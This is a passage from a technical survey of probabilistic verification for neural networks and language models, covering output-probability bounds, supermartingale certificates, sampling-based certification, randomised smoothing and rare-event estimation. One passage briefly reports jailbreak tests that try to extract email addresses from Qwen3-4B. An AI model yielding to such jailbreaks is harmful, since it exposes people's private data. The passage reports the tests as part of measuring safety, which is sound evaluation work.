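A program can treat a response that reaches the length cap of L tokens as finished and check it, as BEAVER does, or leave it undecided, as Spieker and colleagues do. The first choice gives a narrower interval, but the claim covers only the first L tokens. If later text can never undo a violation, the probability of a violation cannot fall as the response gets longer. A proof that a prompt is risky at 32 tokens therefore also holds for longer responses, but a proof that it is safe covers only the first 32 tokens.

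Wadhwa and colleagues encountered this problem with models that write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled the reasoning, then computed bounds for the answer that followed. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted code that passed the security scanner in 164 cases, and the bounds proved the answer risky in 80 of them. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the dangerous line.

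Pruning unlikely tokens saves time and memory, but the verifier must still count their probability in the gap between the lower and upper bounds, as it does with the tail mass outside a box. If the verifier in the refund example dropped "Sorry" and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to 1, it would report a lower bound of 0.62/0.91 ≈ 0.68, although the true probability could be as low as 0.62. Rescaling is correct only when the deployed system also excludes those tokens.

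BEAVER's pruned probability averaged 0.024 on the coding task and 0.018 on the toxicity task. The gap between the upper and lower bounds can never be smaller than the pruned probability, so with similar settings the lower bound usually cannot reach 0.99.

If a prefix violates the specification and no continuation can repair the violation, the verifier can reject every output that begins with that prefix at once. In the refund example, the prefix "Yes," already contains the forbidden word, so its probability of 0.06 also counts as violating and the upper bound drops from 0.95 to 0.89.

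Rejecting a prefix too early could push the upper bound below the true probability. For example, the prefix "Yes" without the comma could still become "Yesterday", which is allowed. For the toxicity task, Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a response as toxic if any of its prefixes is. For the security scanner, they assume that a violation persists. Other requirements, such as ending with a question or producing a complete data file, depend on the finished text, so the verifier has to wait for the end.

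### A gap that stays wide

The unresolved probability has up to three parts, which a program should report separately. More forward passes reduce the part from prefixes that the program could still expand, looser pruning reduces the part lost to pruning, and a higher length limit reduces the part from responses cut off at that limit.

Sometimes the probability is spread too thinly for any of these to help much. In the manufacturing model trained on 70% of the data, about 1.9% of the probability remained undecided even when the program kept every token with a probability of at least 0.01%. Spieker and colleagues call this remainder irreducible. A larger tree would resolve it in principle, but there are far too many continuations to explore.

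Proving an answer safe is harder than finding a violation, because a violation can show up in a short prefix, while a refusal can take many wordings and counts as safe only once it reaches its end or the length cap. On the toxicity task, 301 of the chains of reasoning sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse. The bounds proved the answer safe in only one of these cases, and most of the others remained undecided. A wide gap between the bounds is therefore not evidence that the model is dangerous.

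### Errors of the judge

The bounds apply to the probability that the automatic check passes a response, which may differ from the probability that the response is acceptable. Suppose the check wrongly passes responses with total probability at most a and wrongly fails them with total probability at most b. If the probability of passing the check is between l and u, then the probability that the response is acceptable is between l − a and u + b. In the refund example, errors of 0.03 in each direction would widen the interval from 0.62–0.95 to 0.59–0.98. Both a and b have to be measured on the model's own responses to the prompts in question. If they are estimated from a sample that people have labelled, the final certificate is statistical.

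Wadhwa and colleagues tested how much the classifier's cutoff matters. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. Each count is correct for its cutoff, but choosing a cutoff requires a judgement about what "toxic" means.

When probabilities are very small, one response that the check wrongly flags can account for an entire lower bound on harm. Most of the checks that Nazeri and colleagues describe are lists of forbidden terms, which would also flag a refusal that mentions one of the terms. A lower bound comes with a list of the responses that produced it, so people can read the most likely ones and remove false alarms. They cannot check an upper bound this way, because it depends on every response that the check has passed.

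The token probabilities can also vary slightly between runs of the same served model. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed. A prompt whose bound lies very close to the threshold should therefore remain undecided unless a repeat run gives the same verdict.

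## Systems that run without a time limit

A language model's response can be cut off at a length cap, but a controller that keeps a drone level meets a new gust at every step for as long as it flies. Let sₜ be the state of the whole system at step t, and let wₜ be a random disturbance that is independent of all earlier ones. The system follows the rule

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, wₜ),

where f includes the learned controller. A typical specification says that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most ε. With a limit of T steps, one can chain T copies of f into a single large network and apply the methods for bounded or unbounded inputs. Without a limit, the chain never ends.

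### Why no algorithm covers every system

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a ReLU network with four units per layer that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four such numbers. Each output becomes the next input. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a run from a given box of starting points ever enters a given target box. With a limit of T steps, the question is decidable, and it is NP-complete if T is written in unary and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary.

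In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, a formal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Two coordinates store the tape to the left and right of the current position, using only the base-4 digits 1 and 3. A third holds intermediate results. The fourth rises above zero, and stays there, if the network ever reads an invalid digit. The run enters the target if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that decides whether the run enters the target would solve the halting problem.

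The new preprint's undecidability proof uses a simulation that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag. The proof doesn't depend on the preprint's new component, the detector for invalid digits, because it starts from a single point that encodes an empty tape exactly, leaving no invalid digits to detect. The detector matters for the time-limited results, which concern whole boxes of starting points.

These networks have no disturbances, so they are special cases of the general rule in which f ignores wₜ and the probability of reaching the target is either 0 or 1. Therefore, no algorithm can even determine whether this probability is 0 or 1 for every controller. Adding noise that affects the drone's position but not the controller's memory would not change this.

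The theorem is less informative about noise that disturbs every variable. Each shift of the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 within 27 shifts and ruins the simulation. Bournez and colleagues state that their construction is not robust to such noise. They also expect time-limited questions to become easier for networks that never increase the distance between two states.

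### The bound from a supermartingale

A method can still prove bounds for many individual systems. A supermartingale certificate is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state and meets two conditions:

- V is at least c on every bad state, for some c > 0.
- From every other state, the expected value of V after one step is at most its present value.

If such a V exists, then from the starting state s₀,

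P(ever reaching a bad state) ≤ V(s₀)/c.

The proof has four steps.

1. Freeze the system as soon as it reaches a bad state. This doesn't affect whether it ever reaches one, and the expected value of V now never increases.
2. After t steps, the expected value of V is therefore at most V(s₀).
3. Let qₜ be the probability that the system has reached a bad state by step t. V is at least c on those runs and never negative on the others, so its expected value is at least c·qₜ. Hence qₜ ≤ V(s₀)/c.
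4. The bound is the same for every t, so it also holds for the limit of qₜ, which is the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

Nothing in the proof limits the number of states or their values. V/c plays the same role as the loop invariant in Park induction.

Consider a walk on the integers that starts at 0 and moves up by 1 with probability 0.3 and down by 1 with probability 0.7. The bad states are 10 and above. A natural guess is V(x) = bˣ, whose expected value stays constant if 0.3b + 0.7/b = 1. The solutions are b = 1, which gives only the trivial bound of 1, and b = 7/3. With V(x) = (7/3)ˣ, the starting value is 1 and the smallest value on bad states is (7/3)¹⁰, so

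P(ever reaching 10) ≤ (3/7)¹⁰ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

For this walk the bound is exact.

If we add a floor, so that a downward move at 0 leaves the walk at 0, the expected next value of V at 0 is 0.3·(7/3) + 0.7 = 1.4, which violates the second condition. No other certificate can prove the claim, because it is now false. The walk keeps returning to 0 and starting again from there, so it reaches 10 with probability 1, after about 20,900 steps on average.

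Many real controllers are like the walk with a floor. They hold a system near a set point while the noise continues, and any bad state that the noise can reach from there will eventually occur. The specification then needs a time limit. If V increases by at most β per step on average, the same proof gives

P(reaching a bad state within T steps) ≤ (V(s₀) + βT)/c.

For the walk with a floor, β = 0.4, and the bound is about 0.9% for 100 steps and 8.4% for 1,000.

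### Training a certificate and checking it

Guessing V rarely works for more complicated systems. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, train a small network to serve as V. Its output is a sum of ReLU units, so it can never be negative. They set c = 1, which makes V(s₀) itself the bound, and repeat a loop:

1. Sample states from a box and train the network on them. The loss penalises values below 1 on bad states, expected increases elsewhere, and high values at the start.
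2. Ask Z3, a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, whether any state in the whole of ℝⁿ violates a condition.
3. If Z3 finds such a state, add it to the training samples and train again. If Z3 proves that there is none, the bound is sound.

Training needs the expected next value of V. The program can derive a formula for it from the system's source code, or estimate it by simulating many possible next states. An inaccurate estimate can waste training time but cannot make the final bound wrong, because Z3 checks the exact formula.

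The experiments covered 17 small programs, with ten runs each. They compared the networks with linear certificates, which a standard method based on Farkas' lemma computes directly. The table gives average bounds from the successful runs of the better of the two training methods.

| Program | Linear certificate | Neural certificate | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a road beside a cliff | 0.4546 | 0.0553 | 4 |
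| Robot that drifts away from a hazard | 0.0991 | 0.0268 | 3 |
| Loop whose fault rate changes midway | 0.1819 | 0.1356 | 4 in two layers |
| Loop with a constant fault rate | 0.0181 | 0.0184 | 1 |
| `persist_2d` | none found | 0.1026 | 4 in two layers |

At least eight of the ten runs succeeded for every program and training method, except on one program where training with the formula never worked. Finding and checking a neural certificate took between 6 seconds and about 4 minutes, while the linear method needed less than half a second.

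The neural bounds are sound, but they can be extremely loose. The drifting robot starts at 10, moves up by 1 or down by 2 with equal probability, and must not exceed 100. As before, V(x) = bˣ works, with b ≈ 1.618 (the golden ratio), and gives a bound of about 10⁻¹⁹. The neural certificate gives a bound of only 0.0268, because a sum of three ReLU units bends at most three times, too few to follow an exponential curve over 90 steps.

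These programs also contain no trained controller. The only network in the experiments is the certificate.

### Unbounded states and unbounded noise

Z3's check covers every real state, although the training samples come from a bounded box. Other methods work only on a restricted set of states. A linear function is negative somewhere unless it is constant, so a linear certificate needs a region that the system provably never leaves. Methods that find polynomial certificates through Putinar's theorem need that region to be compact, which for real-valued states means closed and bounded.

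Checking V on a grid also requires a bounded set. The verifier proves that V decreases by some margin at each grid point and uses limits on the slopes of V and f to cover the points in between. If noise can push the system off the grid, the simplest remedy is to count leaving the grid as a failure. The bound then includes the probability of leaving at any time, which may be 1. The alternative is a separate proof for the region outside the grid. When V and the controller are ReLU networks, that region divides into finitely many pieces on which both are linear, so linear bounds may be enough for the proof, as they are for cells with an infinite side.

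The expected next value of V is a finite sum when the noise comes from coin flips, but with normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, the expected value of a ReLU unit involves the normal distribution function, which Z3's polynomial arithmetic cannot express. Cutting off the tails of the noise and counting their probability once, as one does for a single input, is unsound for a system that runs without a time limit, because noise that leaves the permitted range with probability 10⁻¹² at each step will eventually leave it with probability 1. The expected value of V must therefore include the tails at every step.

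An exponential V includes them exactly. Suppose each step of a walk is normally distributed with mean −m and variance s². The expected value of V(x) = e^(ax) stays constant if a = 2m/s², so

P(ever climbing by h) ≤ exp(−2mh/s²).

If a walk has normally distributed steps with mean −0.4 and variance 0.84, the same as the coin-flip walk, the probability that it ever climbs by 10 is at most 7.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the steps are instead Cauchy-distributed, centred at −0.4 with scale 1, the walk is above 0 after n steps with probability about 38% for every n, and it eventually passes 10 with probability 1. No certificate can therefore give a bound below 1 for the Cauchy walk.

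*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) avoids exponential functions by assuming that the noise has a bounded effect. The function V starts at −h or below, is at least 0 on bad states, and decreases by at least ε per step on average. V's change in one step must always lie within an interval of length M. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most exp(−8εh/M²).

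The example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3, with steps drawn uniformly from [−2, 1]. The function V(x) = −9 + 5x/16 satisfies the conditions with h = 8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1. The walk therefore reaches 28.8 with probability at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. A linear V is easy to search for, but no finite M exists for it when the noise is normally distributed. The exponential calculation handles that case because it needs only a finite expected value.

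### Properties of whole infinite runs

Some specifications, such as requiring a warehouse robot to return to its charger infinitely often, cannot be expressed as avoiding a bad state. The charger requirement is an omega-regular property, which means a finite automaton can recognise it by reading an infinite run. Omega-regular properties include everything that linear temporal logic can express about a run.

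Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, 2025) and Henzinger and colleagues each present what they call the first supermartingale certificates for probabilities of such properties. Both use two functions in the proof. V₀ bounds the probability that the system ever leaves a chosen region, and V₁ proves that a run which stays in the region satisfies the property with probability 1.

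In the charger example, V₁ must be non-negative and decrease by at least some ε > 0 per step on average while the robot is away from the charger. It may increase by a limited amount when the robot is there. Since V₁ cannot keep decreasing forever, the robot must keep returning to the charger. More complicated properties need an automaton that tracks the run's progress, and possibly several functions like V₁.

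Abate and colleagues illustrate the method with a gambler who starts with 10 coins and, at each step, gains one with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The game stops at 0. The true probability of ruin is (49/51)¹⁰ ≈ 0.6703. To prove a lower bound, they choose a number y above 10 and bound the probability of reaching it from above. Between 0 and y, the function V₁(x) = y − x falls by 0.02 per step on average, because the gambler wins more often than he loses. The gambler therefore reaches either 0 or y eventually, with probability 1. The certificate gives a lower bound on ruin of 0.62 for y = 50, 0.66 for y = 100 and 0.6702 for y = 200. Applying the same method to the opposite property gives an upper bound.

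Automatic search does less well than these hand-made certificates. Abate and colleagues' program, using polynomials for V₀, proved a lower bound of 0.380 in 9 seconds with degree 2 and 0.621 in 88 seconds with degree 5. The upper bound of 0.671 was very close to the true value because the search for it used an exponential function.

Henzinger and colleagues tested several properties on their random walk and on a version with a controller. They proved a probability of 0.9999 in all 11 cases, which took from 0.35 seconds to almost 3 minutes each. Their search assumes polynomial dynamics and controllers, so it does not apply directly to a neural controller.

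### Completeness of the certificates

A type of certificate is complete if every true bound has one. Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable region exists for any property that doesn't depend on any finite initial part of the run. Every omega-regular property can be put into this form by using an automaton's memory. In general, a region can give a bound within any chosen δ > 0 of the true probability, and for finite Markov chains it can give the exact probability.

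For the proof, let p(s) be the probability of satisfying the property from state s, and let the region contain every state with p(s) ≥ δ.

1. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, p tends to 1 along almost every run that satisfies the property and to 0 along almost every run that violates it.
2. A run that stays in the region keeps p at or above δ, so it satisfies the property with probability 1.
3. A run that leaves does so at a state where p is below δ. Runs that leave and still satisfy the property therefore have a total probability of at most δ.
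4. The probability of staying is then at least p(s₀) − δ.

It remains to prove that runs inside the region satisfy the property, and the usual functions for proving this are incomplete. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a casino in which a gambler with money plays a fair game and a gambler in debt plays an unfavourable one. Every gambler eventually falls into debt for good. But the expected time until a solvent gambler first falls into debt is infinite, so no non-negative function can decrease by a fixed amount per step on average until then.

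Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues solve this by breaking the property into questions about whether the system eventually enters certain regions that it may never leave again. Complete certificates for such questions already exist when the state space is countable. This gives the first complete certificates for omega-regular properties that hold with probability 1 on countable state spaces, and certificates that are complete up to any δ > 0 for other probabilities. The decomposition also works for real-valued states, but completeness there would require a complete certificate for eventually entering a region.

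These theorems are compatible with undecidability because they guarantee only that a suitable function V exists. For example, the function that gives the exact probability of ever reaching a bad state from each state is always a valid V for bounding that probability. If every true bound had a V that an algorithm could write down and check, a search through all candidates would identify every Turing machine that never halts, which is impossible.

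*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* claims that polynomials of sufficiently high degree always exist if the state set is compact and the functions for the probability-1 part exist. By the same argument, this cannot hold for all ReLU systems. The iterated narrow networks have a compact state set, and trying one degree after another would again identify the machines that never halt. The claim needs a further condition, possibly that the probability of success varies continuously with the starting state, since in those networks it jumps between 0 and 1.

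### Finite abstraction by interval Markov models

Another approach replaces the system with a finite model and needs no guess for V. It has three steps:

1. Divide a bounded part of the state space into cells, and add one state for everything outside.
2. For each pair of cells, compute an interval that contains the probability of moving from any point of one cell into the other. A network verifier bounds the controller's output on the cell, and the noise distribution then gives the interval.
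3. Use a model checker to find the lowest and highest probability of the property that the intervals allow.

The finite model is called an interval Markov chain. Bounds computed from it are sound for the original system, and the same model can be used to check many specifications. The computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables. For example, six variables with 20 divisions each give 64 million cells. A certificate, by comparison, is a single function regardless of the number of states.

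When time is also unlimited, a finite model of the coin-flip walk without a floor can give an upper bound far above the true probability. Suppose the model has a state for each integer from −50 to 9, one for all bad states, and one for everything below −50. From that last state, the walk moves up to −50 with probability 0.3 if it is at −51 and 0 if it is lower, so the model gives this transition the interval [0, 0.3]. The upper bound is calculated by always choosing 0.3, which turns −51 into a floor. The upper bound on ever reaching 10 is therefore 1, although the true probability is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. With a limit of one million steps, the model still gives about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

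Combining the two methods improves the upper bound for unlimited time. The certificate V(x) = (7/3)ˣ proves that the probability of a walk below −50 ever reaching 10 is at most (3/7)⁶¹, or about 4 × 10⁻²³. The model can therefore stop any run that falls below −50 and assign it at most that probability of failure. The upper bound for unlimited time is then also 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

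## Certifying by random sampling

Unlike a supermartingale certificate, random sampling does not require an exact description of the system or its noise. The tester draws inputs from the input distribution, runs the system on them and checks each result, so the method also works for a commercial model whose weights are secret.

### How many samples a claim needs

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a random input. If the inputs are independent, the number of failures in N runs has a binomial distribution, which depends only on N and p. This holds whether an input is one number or a million pixels, whether or not texts have a length limit, and even if the tails are so heavy that the input has no mean. The exception is a system that runs without a time limit. Nobody can observe an endless run, so sampling can only certify such a system up to a chosen number of steps.

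Suppose all N runs succeed and the tester wants to claim that p is below ε. If p were ε or more, N clean runs would have probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). This is no more than δ if

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

A tester who follows this rule has probability at most δ of certifying a system that is not good enough. At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the rule requires about 3/ε samples.

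The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, also covers tests in which some runs fail. For k failures in N runs, its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2. Its lower end is the value at which k or more would have probability δ/2, or zero if k = 0. For 12 failures in 200 runs, the 95% interval is 3.1% to 10.2%. A tester who needs only the upper bound can use δ in place of δ/2. With zero failures, that bound is 1 − δ^(1/N), as in the rule above.

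The table gives the number of samples needed at 95% confidence. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples are enough to estimate p to within ±ε.

| Failure rate ε | No failures allowed | Up to 5 failures allowed | Estimate within ±ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 1,050 | 18,445 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 10,500 | 1.8 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 10.5 million | 1.8 × 10¹² |
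| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 10.5 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

A system can meet its specification and still fail the test. The network in the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2), fails with probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ under a standard normal input, which is below the specified limit of 10⁻⁶. Three million samples contain 0.86 failures on average, so the network passes the zero-failure test about 42% of the time. If the tester decides in advance to draw 10.5 million samples and allow up to five failures, the network passes about 91% of the time at the same confidence.

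### SAVER and Lumos

SAVER, the toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, measures each output's signed distance from the safe set, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. It has two rules for choosing the sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the error in the whole estimated distribution of distances and needs as many samples as Hoeffding's inequality. The other, from scenario optimisation, uses only the largest distance in the sample. All three examples use 99.9% confidence.

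| Example | Required probability | DKW samples | Scenario samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network with Cauchy inputs | 0.999 | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | certified |
| Image of the digit 7 with normal noise | 0.99 | 38,005 | 1,251 | not certified |
| TaxiNet, aircraft steering from camera images | 0.9 | 381 | 126 | not certified |

In the TaxiNet example, a simulated Cessna starts 5 metres from the runway's centreline and must be within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres. The 381 simulations took two hours. When an example fails, SAVER computes how much larger the safe set would have to be for it to pass. Here the limit would have to increase from 1 metre to 1.9 metres by the DKW method, or to 2.25 metres by the scenario method.

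The DKW figure guarantees a lower probability than it appears to, because in all three examples Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues set the permitted error of the estimate equal to the permitted failure rate. The 1.9-metre limit contains 90% of the simulated runs, but with an error of up to 10 percentage points, the guaranteed probability is only 0.8. The scenario limit is valid for 0.9 and needs fewer runs than the toolbox requires. The largest of N distances is below the true 90% point only if all N distances are, which has probability 0.9ᴺ, so 66 runs are enough.

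For language models, defining the prompt distribution is often the harder task. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing so. A Lumos program randomly picks elements from a graph, such as "barrier ahead" and "heavy rain", and turns them into a prompt or, through a driving simulator, an image. Each run produces an independent prompt, and the program passes the results to a method such as Clopper-Pearson.

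The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter vision-language models on simulated road scenes, with a stated 200 samples per case. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
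| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

Chaudhary and colleagues highlight Qwen2-VL's right turns in the rain as a critical safety failure. The correct answer there is always "yes", however, and in the example they print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor. That answer is wrong but cautious. Llava's result for stopping in clear weather is more worrying, since a coin toss would be right more often, and in one case the model saw no need to stop for a barrier. (One reported accuracy, 83.2%, is impossible with exactly 200 samples, so at least one case must have used a different number.)

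Lumos can also average deterministic bounds for each prompt instead of single pass/fail results. Ten tests, with 50 prompts each, used jailbreaks to try to extract email addresses from Qwen3-4B. With this method, the intervals for the model's probability of revealing nothing averaged 0.52–0.76. When the program sampled one response per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 0.94–0.99. The two calculations use different output distributions, so the intervals are not comparable.

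### A proposal for regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose statistical certification to give risk-based AI law a measurable standard. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer would then test the system with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and receive a certificate if the computed upper bound on the failure probability is below the authority's limit.

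RoMA randomly perturbs one input many times and each time records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It tests whether these scores look normally distributed, transforms them if they don't, and calculates the failure probability from the fitted normal curve. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Fixing the limit publicly before the test is a strength of Levy and Perl's method, but sampling cannot feasibly verify the limit in their case study, an automatic braking system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ per hour. They write that Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples required for 99% confidence, but they don't calculate it. It is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, each with its own set of perturbations, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images per second. The limit is also per hour,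 while the test measures failures per perturbed image, and a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour.

Fitting a normal curve doesn't avoid this problem. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about six standard deviations from the mean, while the largest of a thousand normal samples is typically a little over three. A goodness-of-fit test on those samples gives very little evidence that the curve fits beyond them. In the validation that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA came within one percentage point of exact results on small collision-avoidance networks. That accuracy is useful for failure rates of several percent but uninformative at 10⁻⁹. The braking study contains no measurements, and Levy and Perl leave a full empirical test to future work.

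### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a worst-case claim about a small region around any point of ℝⁿ. Randomised smoothing does this by replacing a classifier with a smoothed version, whose answer at x is the class that the original most often gives when normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. The certificate takes three steps:

1. Choose the apparent majority class A from a small first sample. Then draw N new noisy copies of x, count how often the classifier answers A, and compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound p_A on the probability of that answer.
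2. Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance d. Of all the sets of inputs that have probability p_A before the move, a half-space on the far side loses the most, and its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ(r) is the probability that a standard normal is at most r.
3. This is still above 1/2 if d < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The smoothed classifier therefore answers A everywhere within that distance.

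If there is also an upper bound p_B on the probability of the second most likely class, the radius is σ/2·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such certificates, gives this form. The same argument works for probabilities other than 1/2, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) applies it to runs of a controller. If an event has probability at least p_L without a disturbance, its probability stays at least q under any disturbance whose total size is below a limit proportional to Φ⁻¹(p_L) − Φ⁻¹(q).

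The network in the running example can be treated as a classifier that outputs "safe" when f(x) ≥ −1, which holds up to x = 5. With σ = 1, noisy copies of x = 0 are safe with probability Φ(5), so the exact radius is 5, the true distance to the first failure. If all N sampled copies are safe, the radius certified at 99.9% confidence is only 3.2 for 10,000 samples, 3.8 for 100,000 and 4.35 for a million. At x = 1,000, 10,000 samples would likewise certify a radius of 3.2 for the output "unsafe", since the method doesn't need a bounded input region.

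The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, so the deployed system must also add the noise and take a majority vote, which multiplies the computation it needs. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing deterministic method, certifying an image takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs, and the rate of false certificates is typically below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% still allows about ten false certificates among 10,000 images.

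The original network also has to classify noisy inputs accurately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports results for an earlier method that uses uniform noise, tested on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. For changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5, the method certified 69.8% of images when the network had been trained with noise and 10.2% when it had not, which is no better than guessing. At a limit of 3.0, the figures were 29.2% and 9.1%.

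Mathias Lécuyer, Jeremy Cohen and their colleagues established the method in 2019. Later work has extended it to other kinds of noise, other measures of distance and image segmentation. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the method still appears to scale to larger models and give better certified accuracy than exact verification. *LipNeXt* now provides a competing method, with deterministic certificates for networks with billions of parameters.

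Most current work tries to reduce the computation required. *RRISE* (2026) lists methods that stop sampling early on easy inputs or reuse results from related classifiers, but notes that these methods still need many noisy runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. The soundness of this calculation depends on how closely the linear version matches the real network. The certified radius is also often smaller than the distance attacks need to succeed. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) narrows this gap by using limits on the network's slope.

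### Events too rare to sample

If a failure has probability 10⁻⁹, plain sampling needs billions of runs. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing inputs from a different distribution, under which failures are common. It then weights each failure by how much less likely its input was under the original distribution.

For the running network, one can draw x from a normal distribution with mean 5 instead of 0. About half of the samples then fail, and each failure gets the weight e^(12.5 − 5x). With 10,000 samples, the typical error is about 2.4% of the true probability. Plain sampling would need about six billion samples for the same precision.

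The method depends on knowing where the failures are. If the network also failed below x = −5, the true probability would be twice as high, but samples centred on 5 would almost never land there. The estimate would be half the true value and look just as precise, so importance sampling doesn't give an upper bound. It can give a lower bound, with 95% confidence, of a twentieth of the estimate, because an unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true value with probability at most 5%.

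In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which models the network's internal values instead of searching for inputs. They tested both methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight distributions of random prompts. The methods estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice, for tokens where this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and the reference values came from 4.3 billion random samples.

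One importance sampler changed the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately, and the other took a random walk through whole prompts. The main extrapolation method split the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, then recombined parts from different samples as if they were independent to turn n samples into n² artificial ones. It did better than a simple fitted normal curve but worse than both importance samplers. Before scoring, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They also point out that search must fail on some systems, such as a secure hash function. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the function, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

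Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu repeated the comparison without that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026). For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no triggering prompt and returned zero. The study added a splitting method, which calculates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For the running network, P(x > 5) is P(x > 1) times P(x > 2 given x > 1), and so on up to P(x > 5 given x > 4), and none of the five factors is below 0.009. On language models, the method applies the same steps to internal values drawn from a fitted distribution.

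When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. The reference values are uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%.

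Parulekar and Liu state that their method is not a certification method. Its fitted distribution can have the wrong tail, and some of the internal values it generates may not correspond to any possible text. More samples would not correct either error.

### How misuse appears

The sample-size rules assume independent draws, a stopping rule fixed in advance and a specification chosen without looking at the data. A report can contain a correct formula even if the evaluation violated one of these conditions. Whether the test distribution matches real use is a separate question.

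Suppose a tester writes 30 requests, rewords each in 100 ways and gets 3,000 acceptable responses. If failure depends on the request and not on the wording, this amounts to 30 independent observations. The test then supports a failure rate below 9.5%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent observations would support. When there are failures, this dependence is visible because they cluster in a few requests. When there are none, the results can't reveal it, so a reader has to check how the prompts were produced.

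Stopping when the result looks good is harder to detect. A system that fails with probability exactly 10⁻³ has a 5% chance of getting through a batch of 2,995 samples without a failure. If the tester starts a new batch after every failed one and reports only the clean batch, the system is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts. Typical signs are an irregular sample size, a bound that barely meets the limit, and no record of earlier batches.

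A tester who wants to keep checking can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct together with the stated confidence. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses such sequences to monitor results continuously. A simpler remedy is to divide δ among the attempts. For a limit of 10⁻³, a first batch given 2.5% needs 3,689 samples, and a second batch given 1.25% needs 4,383.

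The same problem affects the retraining loop that Levy and Perl recommend, in which a developer improves a system that fails the test and then tests it again. If 50 successive versions all miss the target and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one gets a certificate is about 40%.

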